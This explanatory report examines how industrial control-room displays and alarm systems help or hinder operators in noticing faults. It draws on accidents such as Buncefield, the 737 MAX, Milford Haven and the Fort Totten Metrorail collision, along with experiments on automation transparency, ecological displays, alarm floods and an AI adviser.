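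On the night of 10 December 2005, a large tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol from a pipeline. Soon after three the next morning, the level gauge stuck with the tank about two-thirds full. The screen showed a flat line while petrol kept flowing in. The high-level alarms did not sound because they used the same gauge, and a separate switch near the top, which should have stopped the filling, did not work. At about half past five, petrol began to overflow and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded at 06:01 and injured 43 people. The stuck sensor imagined in the first section is almost the same case, but with a much smaller tank.

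### Command, age and trend

At Three Mile Island, the operators needed to see the valve's measured position beside the position the automation had ordered. The two differ for a while after every command, because a valve takes time to move. If the water tank's inlet valve takes a minute to move, the display can mark any difference that lasts longer than, say, 75 seconds. The position switch can also fail, so a flow or temperature reading from the pipe downstream of the valve is a useful second check.

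A display should also mark readings that are out of date. If the link to a tank's sensor breaks, the last reading stays on the screen, and the display can grey it out once it is older than a few refresh cycles. The alarm printer at Three Mile Island would have misled people less if each page had shown how late it was.

This would not have helped at Buncefield, where the link worked but the reading had stopped changing. A display can detect a frozen gauge by counting repeated readings. Suppose the level in a healthy tank ripples enough that each reading has an even chance of repeating the one before. Twenty repeats in a row then have a probability of about one in a million. At one reading every five seconds, the display could mark a frozen sensor after 100 seconds, and a healthy tank would trigger the mark by chance about three times a year. Waiting for thirty repeats takes 50 seconds longer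 and reduces the false marks to about one in 340 years. The test fails if a heavy filter removes the ripple, or if the software sends a value only when it changes.

Engineers often recommend trend lines, which show where a value has been and how fast it is changing. The display also has to show the expected trend beside the actual one, because a flat line that is correct for a tank at rest is wrong for one that is filling. The expected level could be a second line calculated from the flow in and out.

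In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviewers, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) set a broader rule that a display should represent both the automation and the part of the plant it acts on. In their example, as in the first section, a working level control hides a leak in a tank. Once the pump can no longer keep up, operators have to work out quickly whether the automation or the tank has failed. O'Hara and colleagues also want displays to show the automation's goals, status, progress, reasoning and difficulties, and who is responsible for what. They acknowledge that the evidence for these guidelines is limited. Many of the studies they reviewed had students do simple tasks on desktop screens, and there was much less research on display design than on trust or levels of automation.

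### Transparent can mean visible or invisible

Designers use the term "automation transparency" for the aim of showing operators what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, define it as the principle that operators should be able to directly observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects.

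In other fields, "transparency" means nearly the opposite. People who build remote-controlled robots call a system transparent if its users forget it is there and feel as if they are handling the distant object directly. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, call this "seeing-through" transparency and the operator's kind "seeing-into" transparency. They would prefer to call the operator's kind "apparency", a word Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank coined in 1978. That word has not caught on, so from here on "transparency" means that operators can see into the automation.

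Hiding what automation is doing can be sensible. Electronic stability control in cars saves thousands of lives a year by braking individual wheels during a skid, without the driver's approval. A driver could do nothing useful with a continuous report of its actions.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made a similar choice for the 737 MAX, with disastrous results. The company wanted to put larger, more efficient engines on an airframe from the 1960s. They did not fit under the wing in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, which made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too far and risk a stall. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the new model handle like the old ones. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high during manual flight, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the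 nose down.

Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019. Both times it forced the nose down, and the pilots tried to counter it without understanding what was happening. All 346 people on the two flights died. Nothing in the cockpit showed that MCAS was active or what it was doing. Boeing had left it out of the crew's operations manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model.

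Skraaning and colleagues argue that Boeing hid MCAS on purpose. They cite US Congressional hearings, which revealed email requests to remove MCAS from the manual and training material. Minutes of a Boeing meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification and training. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, accepted the approach. Skraaning and colleagues add that designers may also have worried about giving pilots too many indications, though there is little documentation of this.

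Early in the design, Boeing considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed. It later merged this light with the failure indicator for a related system. Such a light might not have helped much, because MCAS was working as programmed. Pilots needed to see that something was moving the stabiliser, and why.

According to Skraaning and colleagues, the case does not refute the idea of invisible automation. They speculate that MCAS might have been safe without a display if it had relied on agreement between several sensors, with better maintenance and a less confusing cockpit. They leave open which features of a problem should decide whether automation can go without a display. One test, drawn from the accidents, is whether the company depends on the people on duty as the backup. If it does, it can't hide the automation from them. Boeing treated MCAS as something pilots need not know about,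 yet relied on them to correct it if it went wrong.

### Three experiments with licensed crews

Skraaning and Jamieson reported three experiments testing whether a transparent display helps operators, using licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator at Halden.

Two of them concerned component-level automation, such as controllers, interlocks and short automatic programs. Some crews used a conventional interface, while others used a transparent version that showed automatic activity next to the relevant valve or pump. The transparent version also had separate pages with more detail on controllers and programs, and it described the automation's activity in both words and graphics.

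The third experiment appears to be the 2009 one from the previous section, in which a single automatic system started up a cold reactor. With the conventional interface, operators had to infer what the system was doing from the plant's measurements. The transparent interface added two displays, which showed the current part of the sequence, any alerts, upcoming actions, and a history of the system's actions.

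Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, record how the transparent displays changed each measure:

| Measure | Component automation | Automatic start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations in the process that operators detected | More | Fewer |
| Response to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
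| Goals reached, such as steps of a start-up completed | More | No difference |
| Perceived difficulty of the work | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in one experiment, unchanged in the other | No difference |
| Checks of system information | | Fewer |

Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency appears to work for component automation, but advised caution about extending it to systems that act as agents and carry out whole procedures. The most relevant result here, in the top row of the table, is that showing operators more about the start-up system made them worse at noticing that the plant was departing from its normal course.

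Situation awareness improved only in the experiment where spoken feedback gave the cause of a failure as well as reporting that it had happened. Operators rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, which van de Merwe and colleagues note may reflect confidence more than knowledge. Detection and response time are better evidence because they don't depend on self-ratings.

#### Why the start-up displays did not help

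Skraaning and colleagues cite the 2009 experiment as a case in which transparency may overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Distraction fits the results better than overload, because operators did not rate the work as harder. The component displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment, so operators could see both at a glance. The start-up displays were separate, so operators were not looking at the plant while they read them.

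The earlier formula for mean delay gives an idea of how much this might delay detection. An operator who checks every 10 minutes, as before, needs 15 on average to notice a deviation. If one check in three goes to the automation's own display, the average interval between checks of the plant grows to 15 minutes and the mean delay to 22.5. The extra display would have to make up those 7.5 minutes, for example by showing the operator where to look.

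Operators may also have checked less because they trusted what they read. A list of completed steps gives the impression that somebody has already verified each one. But distraction would explain the drop in checks too.

The displays also differed in what they described. The component displays showed an action and its effect in the same place, but a list of procedure steps shows what the system has done and little about how the plant responded. Crews already knew controllers and interlocks from their daily work, but none had worked with automation that ran a whole plant. Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether people should deal with many small automatic agents or with one agent that represents all of them, and reported finding no useful guidance in existing research.

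The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the kind of automation, the placement of the information and its content all changed together. A researcher could separate them by showing the start-up system's actions on the ordinary plant displays, next to the equipment. If detection improved, the separate screens would have been the problem.

### How much reasoning should the automation show?

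The evidence from other fields is mostly favourable, but it concerns a different kind of work. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments. Nine were military, and only one article, on the Halden experiments, came from the nuclear industry. Twelve studies used students or other people without expertise in the task. The reviewers found a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, usually without added workload, when people judged the automation's proposals or supervised it and could step in. They did not extend this conclusion to people who could only monitor the automation.

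According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed, both in routine work and when the automation failed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation. That dependence is good when the automation is right, but the start-up experiment suggests it may weaken people's checks.

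Many of these studies followed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues developed for military use. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the model as having three levels. The first covers the automation's goals, intentions and proposed actions, the second its reasoning, and the third what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. At the water tank, a first-level display would show that the controller is filling the tank to 75 per cent. The second level would add that electricity is cheap until six, and the third that the water should reach 75 per cent between half past two and three.

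The model is popular but weakly supported. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found that performance and trust only sometimes improved from one level to the next, as the model predicts. Workload followed the predictions in only a few parts of the data. Few studies had measured situation awareness, and the best results were small effects. The review prints η² values (the share of variation that a factor explains) of 0.6 to 0.7 for these effects, which would be very large, so a misplaced decimal point seems likely. Designers had also interpreted the levels differently, even within the laboratory that proposed the model, so a poor result might reflect the display rather than the theory. Most of the studies could not show the benefit of the first level because they had no comparison condition without transparency.

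*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information improved performance only when the automation also recommended a decision. Control-room staff who supervise an automatic controller seldom receive a recommendation, and they may not know there is a decision to make.

#### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, by Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports one of the better tests, in which 34 professional ship's navigators interpreted the displays of an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. They worked through sixteen traffic situations, presumably half simple and half complex, with four levels of transparency that varied how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

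Navigators understood the situation better when the display was more transparent, and their workload did not rise. Heavy traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but the more transparent displays cancelled this effect. However, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do when the display also showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is short.

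Spending a few more seconds reading the automation's reasoning would be worthwhile when a tank takes hours to overflow, but not in the last half-minute of the Iberian blackout. A display can suit both situations by showing the action at once and keeping the reasoning one click away. A later section covers the separate problem of whether a learning controller can supply reasoning that is both readable and true.

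Showing the automation's reasoning cannot expose every fault. With the stuck sensor from the first section, even a display that showed all of the controller's reasoning would show a goal, a reading and a conclusion that agreed while the tank filled up. To expose the fault, the display must include information that the controller does not use.

### Displays built on physical laws

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, bases displays on the physical constraints that a plant has to obey. The displays show measurements in relation to each other, so that a broken relationship stands out. An ordinary plant screen, known as a mimic diagram, shows pipes, valves and vessels with a number beside each, so the operator has to work out whether the numbers are consistent.

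The simplest constraint is the conservation of mass. For the tank:

change in volume per hour = flow in − flow out.

If 45 cubic metres an hour flow into the 100-cubic-metre tank and 40 flow out, the level rises by 5 percentage points an hour. An ecological display could draw the two flows as bars, one above the other, with a line joining their ends. The line leans when the flows differ, and the level should move in the direction of the lean. An operator who sees a leaning line beside a motionless level can tell without calculating that something is wrong.

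The same check works for energy. In a power plant's condenser, seawater takes up the heat that the steam gives off. If 50 cubic metres of seawater a second warm by 10 degrees, they carry away roughly 2,000 megawatts. If the steam readings imply a much larger figure, either a measurement is wrong or the heat is going somewhere else.

A broken balance shows that there is a fault but may not identify it. At the tank, three different faults can produce a level that looks flat while more water flows in than out:

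| Fault | Level on the screen | Flow meters | Inlet valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level sensor sticks, then demand falls | Flat | More in than out | Has not moved |
| The outlet pipe leaks before the meter, and the controller compensates | Flat | More in than out | Has opened further |
| The outflow meter starts to read too low | Flat | More in than out | Has not moved |

The valve position distinguishes the leak from the other faults. The stuck sensor and the faulty meter look identical, so staff would need a second level gauge or an on-site check by a technician to tell them apart.

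#### A test with unanticipated events

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested such displays in a full-scope simulator of a boiling water reactor, with six licensed crews from the plant it reproduced. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the results concern only the turbine operators because the new displays covered only the turbine side.

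Lau and colleagues compared three kinds of display. The traditional ones were computer versions of the plant's old wall panels, the advanced ones added small trend graphs and other graphics to the same diagrams, and the ecological ones followed the method just described. Each crew trained for six hours on the first day and one hour on the second, then worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the disturbances in three scenarios but not the faults in the other three.

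Each scenario ran for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, to test monitoring, and then for about half an hour, to test how operators handled the disturbance. Experts had listed beforehand what a good operator would do at each point, and an expert scored each item from 0 to 3 during the run. The analysis then controlled for the operators' own ratings of their workload.

The ecological displays gave a marked advantage in the minutes before the first alarm in scenarios with unanticipated faults, but made little difference otherwise. The combined effect of display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores (ω² = 0.12).

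Control rooms most need help when no alarm has sounded and no procedure describes the fault. Lau and colleagues point to how designers choose what to show. Designers usually list the events they expect and supply the information for each. Mass and energy balances, however, hold for every event, including those nobody has thought of.

The evidence is encouraging but thin. Six crews worked once in each combination of display and scenario type, so each average is based on six scores. Theory also predicted an advantage in dealing with unfamiliar faults after the alarm, but none appeared. The scores measured whether operators did what experts thought they should, not how long they took to notice a problem. The expert who scored them could presumably see which displays they were using. The nuclear result has some support from an earlier test by Jamieson with professional operators in a petrochemical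 simulator, which agreed with many of the laboratory findings.

### Overview screens and the cost of searching

A well-designed display page helps operators only while they have it open. In old control rooms, instruments covered the walls and operators could see most of the plant by looking up, though at Three Mile Island they would have had to walk round the panel to read the gauges that mattered. With computer screens, operators can call up everything from one chair, but most of it is out of view at any moment. At Buncefield, the tank gauges shared a single screen, and staff could view only one tank in full at a time.

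Operators who have to page through screens can take a long time to notice a fault. Suppose a water company has thirty tanks, each on its own page, and an operator needs 10 seconds to call up and read a page. One round takes five minutes. If the operator can spend a fifth of the shift on these rounds, they check each tank every 25 minutes. If they have a 50% chance of noticing a fault at each check, the mean delay is 37.5 minutes.

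Now suppose one overview screen shows all thirty tanks, with a small trend for each, and the operator can scan it in 20 seconds. If the operator spends the same fifth of the shift scanning, they can do so every 100 seconds. The small trends are harder to read, so the chance of noticing a fault in one look might fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Even then, the mean delay before the operator notices a fault would be only 7.5 minutes.

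This works only if the fault is visible on the overview. Thirty level readings, however well arranged, would make a tank with a stuck sensor look healthy. An overview has to show the results of the comparisons described above, such as a mark beside any tank whose level disagrees with its flows, and leave the details to the page behind it. O'Hara and colleagues likewise ask for displays that let staff judge the overall state at a glance and find more detail when they need to step in. They also want operating the displays to take as little work as possible.

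Making automation easy to check may motivate operators to check it, as well as save them time. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015) write in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* that operators are more likely to monitor automation if the display makes monitoring simple. This is plausible, since an operator on a night shift may be reluctant to open thirty pages on which nothing has happened for a year.

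### A display for one controller

A panel for the water tank's level controller can combine these rules. The operator opens it from the overview, where the tank otherwise appears as a small trend. At twenty past midnight, when the program in the first section has just raised the target and a new operator suspects a jammed valve, the panel might show the following.

| Part of the panel | Content |
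|---|---|
| Mode | Automatic since 14:05 |
| Target | 75 per cent; the night program raised it from 60 at 00:00 |
| Level | 62 per cent, measured 4 seconds ago |
| Inlet valve | Ordered 80 per cent open, measured 79 |
| Flow | 46 cubic metres an hour in, 40 out |
| Forecast | Reaches 75 per cent at about 02:30 and then holds |
| Protection | Separate float switch shuts the valve at 95 per cent; last tested 3 September |

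The display names the mode in words rather than with a single small letter. The operator can see that the valve is responding to commands, that the level is rising because the target has changed, and that it will stop well below the top. This lets the operator rule out the suspected fault in a few seconds.

Below the table, a graph shows three lines for the last four hours: the target, the measured level, and the level predicted from the flow meters. The prediction starts from the measured level four hours ago, adds what has flowed in since then and subtracts what has flowed out. Over a much longer period it would be unreliable, because small errors in the meters add up. If about 40 cubic metres an hour pass through the tank and each meter may be wrong by 1 per cent, the prediction can drift by 0.8 points an hour, which is 3.2 points in four hours and 19 in a day.

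The graph and the overview should therefore mark any gap of more than 4 points. If the sensor sticks and the tank fills by 5 points an hour, the mark appears after 48 minutes with accurate meters, and after just under an hour and a half in the worst case. The interlock in the first section would have acted after seven hours. When the operator opens the panel, the valve position helps them tell a stuck sensor from a leak.

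If the meters are accurate, a leak of 3 cubic metres an hour would produce the same mark after about 80 minutes, even though the controller holds the level steady. A leak of half a cubic metre an hour would not, because it opens a gap of only 2 points in four hours, which is within the meters' error. Better meters would reveal it sooner, as would a comparison over many nights, when customers use little water and the leak makes up more of the flow.

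## When do alarms help staff notice, and when do they get in the way?

A mark on a display helps only if somebody is looking at that display. An alarm uses sound and flashing lights to draw operators' attention from other work, so it distracts them even when nothing is wrong. Staff can be left without alarms, as they were at FirstEnergy in 2003 when the alarm software stopped without any indication, or get so many that they can't pick out the one that matters.

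### Designing a single alarm

When designing an alarm, the engineer first chooses a condition that an operator can act on, such as a tank close to overflowing. A pump that starts on schedule needs no response, so it belongs in the event log.

At the water tank, an alarm limit of 85 per cent gave staff 15 minutes before the tank was full when the level rose by 1 percentage point a minute. A limit of 70 per cent would give them 30 minutes, but the alarm would also sound every time the night program filled the tank to 75 per cent.

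A limit alone can produce a great many alarms. Suppose ripples make the measured level swing half a point above and below its average every ten seconds. While the average sits at 85, the reading crosses the limit six times a minute, and the alarm sounds 360 times an hour. Engineers call this chattering and have two settings to stop it:

- A deadband separates the level at which the alarm sounds from the level at which it clears. If it sounds at 85 and clears only below 83, the ripples can't reset it.
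- A time delay holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed above the limit for a while, say 15 seconds. Each ripple keeps the reading above 85 for only about 5 seconds, so the alarm waits until the whole ripple is above the limit.

The delay shortens the warning staff get. At 1 point a minute, the average takes 30 seconds to climb from 85 to 85.5, and the delay adds another 15, so staff get about 45 seconds less warning. Industry guidance suggests a deadband of 5 per cent and a delay of 60 seconds as starting values for a level signal. A 60-second delay hardly matters for a tank that takes all night to overflow, but it would make matters worse at the tank that filled in 7.5 minutes, where the operator was already half a minute too late.

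The engineer then sets a priority, based on how bad the consequence is and how soon the operator must act, and writes down the expected response. For the tank, the record might look like this:

| Item | High-level alarm |
|---|---|
| Sounds | Level above 85 per cent for 15 seconds |
| Clears | Level below 83 per cent |
| Likely causes | Inlet valve stuck open, wrong setpoint, sudden fall in demand |
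| Consequence | Overflow about 15 minutes later, or sooner if the tank fills faster |
| Response | Compare the level with the flow meters and close the inlet valve; if it does not move, stop the supply pump |
| Priority | Medium |
| Weakness | Uses the same sensor as the controller |

If nobody can fill in the row for the response, the signal should not be an alarm.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

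Three documents provide the usual benchmarks. ISA-18.2 (2016 edition) is an American standard from the International Society of Automation. The international standard IEC 62682 (second edition, 2022) grew out of it and uses much the same figures. EEMUA 191 (fourth edition, 2024) is a guide from a British-based association of companies that run industrial plants.

The two standards recommend the following for each operator position:

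| Measure | Recommended value |
|---|---|
| Average rate | About 144 a day, or one every 10 minutes; about 288 a day is the most an operator can manage |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under about 1 per cent |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | Under about 1 per cent, and 5 per cent at most |
| Chattering alarms | None |
| Alarms that have stood for more than a day | Fewer than five |
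| Priorities | About 80 per cent low, 15 per cent medium, 5 per cent high |

An alarm flood begins when more than 10 alarms reach one operator within 10 minutes. EEMUA's guide has long used a similar scale for the 10 minutes after a major upset: fewer than 10 alarms should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and with more than 100, operators will probably abandon the alarm system.

These figures come mostly from industrial experience and judgement, not from experiments that measured where performance breaks down. The daily target is an average, so a flood of 144 alarms in one hour followed by 23 silent hours would meet it. That is why the standards count the ten-minute periods separately. None of the measures shows whether the alarms are true.

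### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

On a Sunday morning, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several of its units. Staff kept one of them running, a cracking unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. For hours, liquid flowed into a vessel in that unit while the vessel's outlet valve was shut. The liquid then entered the pipes that led to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. It overfilled a drum meant to catch liquid and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 13:23, about five hours after the storm, injuring 26 people.

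In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the official investigation report of 1997. If they had divided the alarms equally, each would have had less than 5 seconds to read an alarm, understand it and act. Each would also have received about 125 alarms in ten minutes, more than twelve times the standards' threshold for an alarm flood.

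*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, states that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It lists other causes. The control system showed a shut valve as open, a false indication like the one at Three Mile Island. The screens gave no overview of the process, the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

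The alarm flood can't explain the accident by itself, because it came in the last 11 minutes and the vessel had been filling for hours before that. During those hours, operators needed a display comparing what went into the vessel with what came out, like the mass-balance displays in the previous section. Alarms on individual measurements don't provide that comparison, however many there are.

IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, recommends limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, with a documented response for each. It also recommends a critical high-level alarm on flare drums, so that someone starts pumping the liquid out in time. These recommendations conflict, because after an accident there is nearly always one more alarm that would have helped. A company that adds an alarm after every accident and never removes any will end up with another alarm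 flood.

### Fort Totten, 22 June 2009

The alarms at Milford Haven came in a burst, whereas NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes alarms that arrived throughout every week on Washington's Metrorail.

Like the line at Urda, Metrorail detects trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends a signal through a section of track, and if a receiver at the other end picks it up, the section counts as empty. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the section counts as occupied, and automatic equipment slows or stops the trains behind.

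On 17 June 2009, technicians replaced a part on a section of track near Fort Totten station and had to raise the transmitter's power. At the higher power, a stray signal leaked between the electronic modules, and the receiver could not distinguish it from the real one. The section then showed as empty while trains were on it. For five days it failed to detect almost every train, but the trains continued into the next section, which detected them.

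On 22 June, a train entered the faulty section at only about 25 mph. When the section stopped detecting it, the train stopped receiving speed commands and came to a halt entirely inside the section, where the automatic equipment could not detect it. The equipment sent a 55 mph speed command to the train behind. That train's driver applied the emergency brakes when she saw the stationary train, but too late to avoid a collision, and she and eight other people on her train died.

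#### Eight thousand alarms a week

The control-room software could recognise some track faults by comparing neighbouring sections. It issued a "failed-vacant" alarm when a section appeared empty although a train should have been on it, and a "failed-occupied" alarm when a section appeared occupied with no train nearby. Across the whole network, the system produced about 3,000 failed-vacant and 5,000 failed-occupied alarms every week, an average of one every 76 seconds.

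The company had classed these alarms as minor because there were so many. If no controller acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it, and the symbol on the screen went back to normal.

The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. But it also found that the alarms cancelled themselves and required no action, and that it was unclear what controllers should have done about them. It concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to know that a collision was coming. A controller who let one of these alarms disappear was using the system as the company had set it up. Under the definition used here, they were audible log entries rather than alarms.

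The software could also hide trouble by removing a train from the screen without an alarm, which it did if every sign of the train vanished for 30 seconds. Faulty sections often made the software display trains that did not exist, and this rule deleted more than 1,000 of these "ghost trains" a week. It could also delete a real train that had stopped in a section unable to detect it.

Even a perfect list of alarms would probably not have let controllers stop the second train in time, because their displays were not designed to prevent collisions. Staff had a better chance of noticing the fault in the five days before the collision. About 100 of the network's 3,000 sections caused most of the alarms, so the other 2,900 produced, on average, fewer than 1.4 a week each. A section that suddenly missed nearly every train should have stood out on a daily list of alarms per section, unless it was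 already one of the 100 that caused most of them. The software stored the data for such a list and could produce custom reports from it.

### One real alarm in 22

Alarms can be mostly false even when the equipment behind them is good. Suppose an alarm watches a controller that develops a real fault once every 1,000 hours. The alarm catches 95 per cent of the faults and gives one false alarm every 50 hours. In 1,000 hours it produces 0.95 real alarms on average and 20 false ones. The share of real alarms is

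0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 20) = 4.5 per cent,

or about 1 in 22. As with the operator's own suspicions in the first section, the false alarms win because faults are so rare.

| Change to the alarm | Faults caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1 in 22 |
| It catches every fault | 100% | 1 in 21 |
| One false alarm every 500 hours instead of 50 | 95% | About 1 in 3 |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 90% | About 11 in 12 |

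The last row assumes that each false alarm lasts six minutes, so that two rarely overlap by chance, and that the detectors share no sensor or power supply. Requiring the detectors to agree doubles the share of missed faults, from 5 to 10 per cent, and a company has to decide whether it can accept that.

An operator who supervises thirty such controllers receives about 15 alarms a day, and 21 out of every 22 are false. The benchmarks would not reveal this problem, because 15 alarms a day is only a tenth of the recommended limit.

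The same equipment is very reliable when it gives no alarm. In an eight-hour shift without an alarm, the chance that a particular controller has developed a fault that the alarm missed is 0.8 per cent times 5 per cent, or about 1 in 2,500. The operator learns from experience that most alarms are false and that there is almost never a fault without one.

If each check takes five minutes, the operator spends about an hour and three-quarters on false alarms for every real fault found. Responding is still worth the time if an overflow would flood a street, but not if it would only wet a concrete yard.

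### How people respond to alarms they doubt

Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, distinguished two ways in which people depend on a warning system: compliance, which is acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. False alarms should therefore weaken compliance, and events the system misses should weaken reliance.

Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in 2007 with 32 students who steered a marker on a screen while an automatic aid helped them watch a simulated system for failures. When the aid tended to miss failures, the students relied on it less, as Meyer's distinction predicts. When it tended to give false alarms, they both complied with it less and relied on it less, and their overall performance suffered more. Compliance and reliance were therefore not fully independent. One likely reason is that a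 false alarm interrupts people and they remember it, while they may never find out about a miss.

In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and two colleagues gave students alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. An operator who did this with the alarm above would respond to one in 22 alarms and deal with only about 4 per cent of the real faults. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the range tested, and the students had little to lose by ignoring an alarm.

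Professionals may cope better with false alarms. In 2009, Wickens and his colleagues analysed records of 495 conflict alerts at American air traffic control centres. About 45 per cent of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they left more true alerts unanswered or responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

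The difference probably lies in what else people can see. Air traffic controllers can check an alert against the radar picture, while an operator whose only evidence is the alarm has to guess. A display that shows the level, the flows and the valve position therefore makes a doubtful alarm less harmful, because the operator can check it in seconds. The American alerts were also right more than half the time, so the records don't show what controllers would do if 21 out of 22 were false.

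### Removing alarms without hiding faults

Companies usually begin with rationalisation, in which a team of engineers and operators goes through every alarm and fills in a record like the one for the tank. The team removes alarms that need no response from operators and corrects limits and priorities. Reviewing 2,000 alarms at ten minutes each takes 333 hours of meetings. Repairing the equipment that produces the most alarms first brings results sooner. Across the Metrorail network, about 3 per cent of track sections produced more than half the alarms.

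A team deciding which alarms to remove can judge each one only against the faults it has thought of. An alarm that seems useless may be the only evidence of a fault nobody foresaw. Moving it to the event log keeps the evidence, but staff might not see it in time.

Shelving lets an operator silence an alarm for a limited time, for instance while a technician replaces a sensor. An alarm that operators shelve every day needs repair. Shelving stops a known nuisance at once, but the next shift may not know the alarm is off. Control-room software can reduce this risk by ending the silence automatically and listing shelved alarms at every handover.

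State-based suppression automatically hides alarms for conditions that are normal in the plant's current state. If an operator has stopped a pump, for example, the software hides the pump's low-flow alarm. This can prevent floods of alarms during shutdowns, when many measurements leave their usual range together. It fails when the software misidentifies the plant's state, or when a real fault begins in a state where the alarm is normally meaningless. At Enbridge, a rule that suppressed leak alarms during shutdowns would have hidden the first leak alarm after the rupture. Metrorail's deletion of ghost trains carried the same risk.

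Alarm grouping combines alarms that share a cause into one. If a power failure stops six pumps, the operator receives "power lost in building 2" instead of six pump alarms. If a seventh pump then fails for a different reason, the software may add its alarm to the group, and the operator could miss it. The group alarm should sound again when an alarm is added, and the operator should be able to open it to see the order of events.

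Each of these remedies can hide a real fault from staff. A company should therefore log every suppressed signal and why it was suppressed, and test whether an alarm for a real fault would still reach staff. For a few dangerous conditions, such as a nearly full petrol tank, it can forbid suppression.

### Alarm priorities and an AI adviser in a flood

One experiment compared several kinds of help for people dealing with alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, report on 92 volunteers who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, of whom 87 entered the analysis. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. They received an hour of training and then worked through three scenarios, in one of four groups:

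- Group 1 had an alarm list without priorities, and procedures on paper.
- Group 2 had prioritised alarms, and procedures on paper.
- Group 3 had prioritised alarms, and procedures on a screen.
- Group 4 had all that group 3 had, plus an AI adviser that detected faults early, described what they might lead to and proposed a shortened list of steps.

In the two easier scenarios, either the pressure control of a methanol tank or its nitrogen supply failed. The AI adviser helped here. Group 4 reacted faster than group 3, restored the pressure sooner and had fewer alarms. In the easiest scenario, though, almost everyone in every group succeeded.

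In the third scenario, an alarm flood, a temperature control failed and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The AI adviser was not clearly better than on-screen procedures. Group 4 acknowledged more alarms, but the difference in errors could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.176). Only prioritising the alarms reduced the error rate significantly (p = 0.034). Even this result is fragile, because the comparison of groups 1 and 2 involved 31 statistical tests, and one or two of those would be expected to fall below the usual threshold by chance.

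#### Two models, two winners

Amazu and colleagues then fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. For the flood, the models disagree about which support was best:

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no priorities, paper | 22% | 31% |
| 2: priorities, paper | 52% | 38% |
| 3: priorities, screen | 36% | 43% |
| 4: priorities, screen, AI adviser | 31% | 45% |

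The regression appears to treat the group number as a quantity, with a single coefficient. If so, it can only show every step from group 1 to group 4 moving the outcome in the same direction. The Bayesian network, a model built from linked probabilities, can let each group differ in each scenario, so its figures are probably closer to what happened. But each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the gap between 52 and 31 per cent amounts to about five people. Both models put group 1 last, but neither supports a claim that paper works better than AI in a flood, or the reverse.

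#### Why the adviser did not help more

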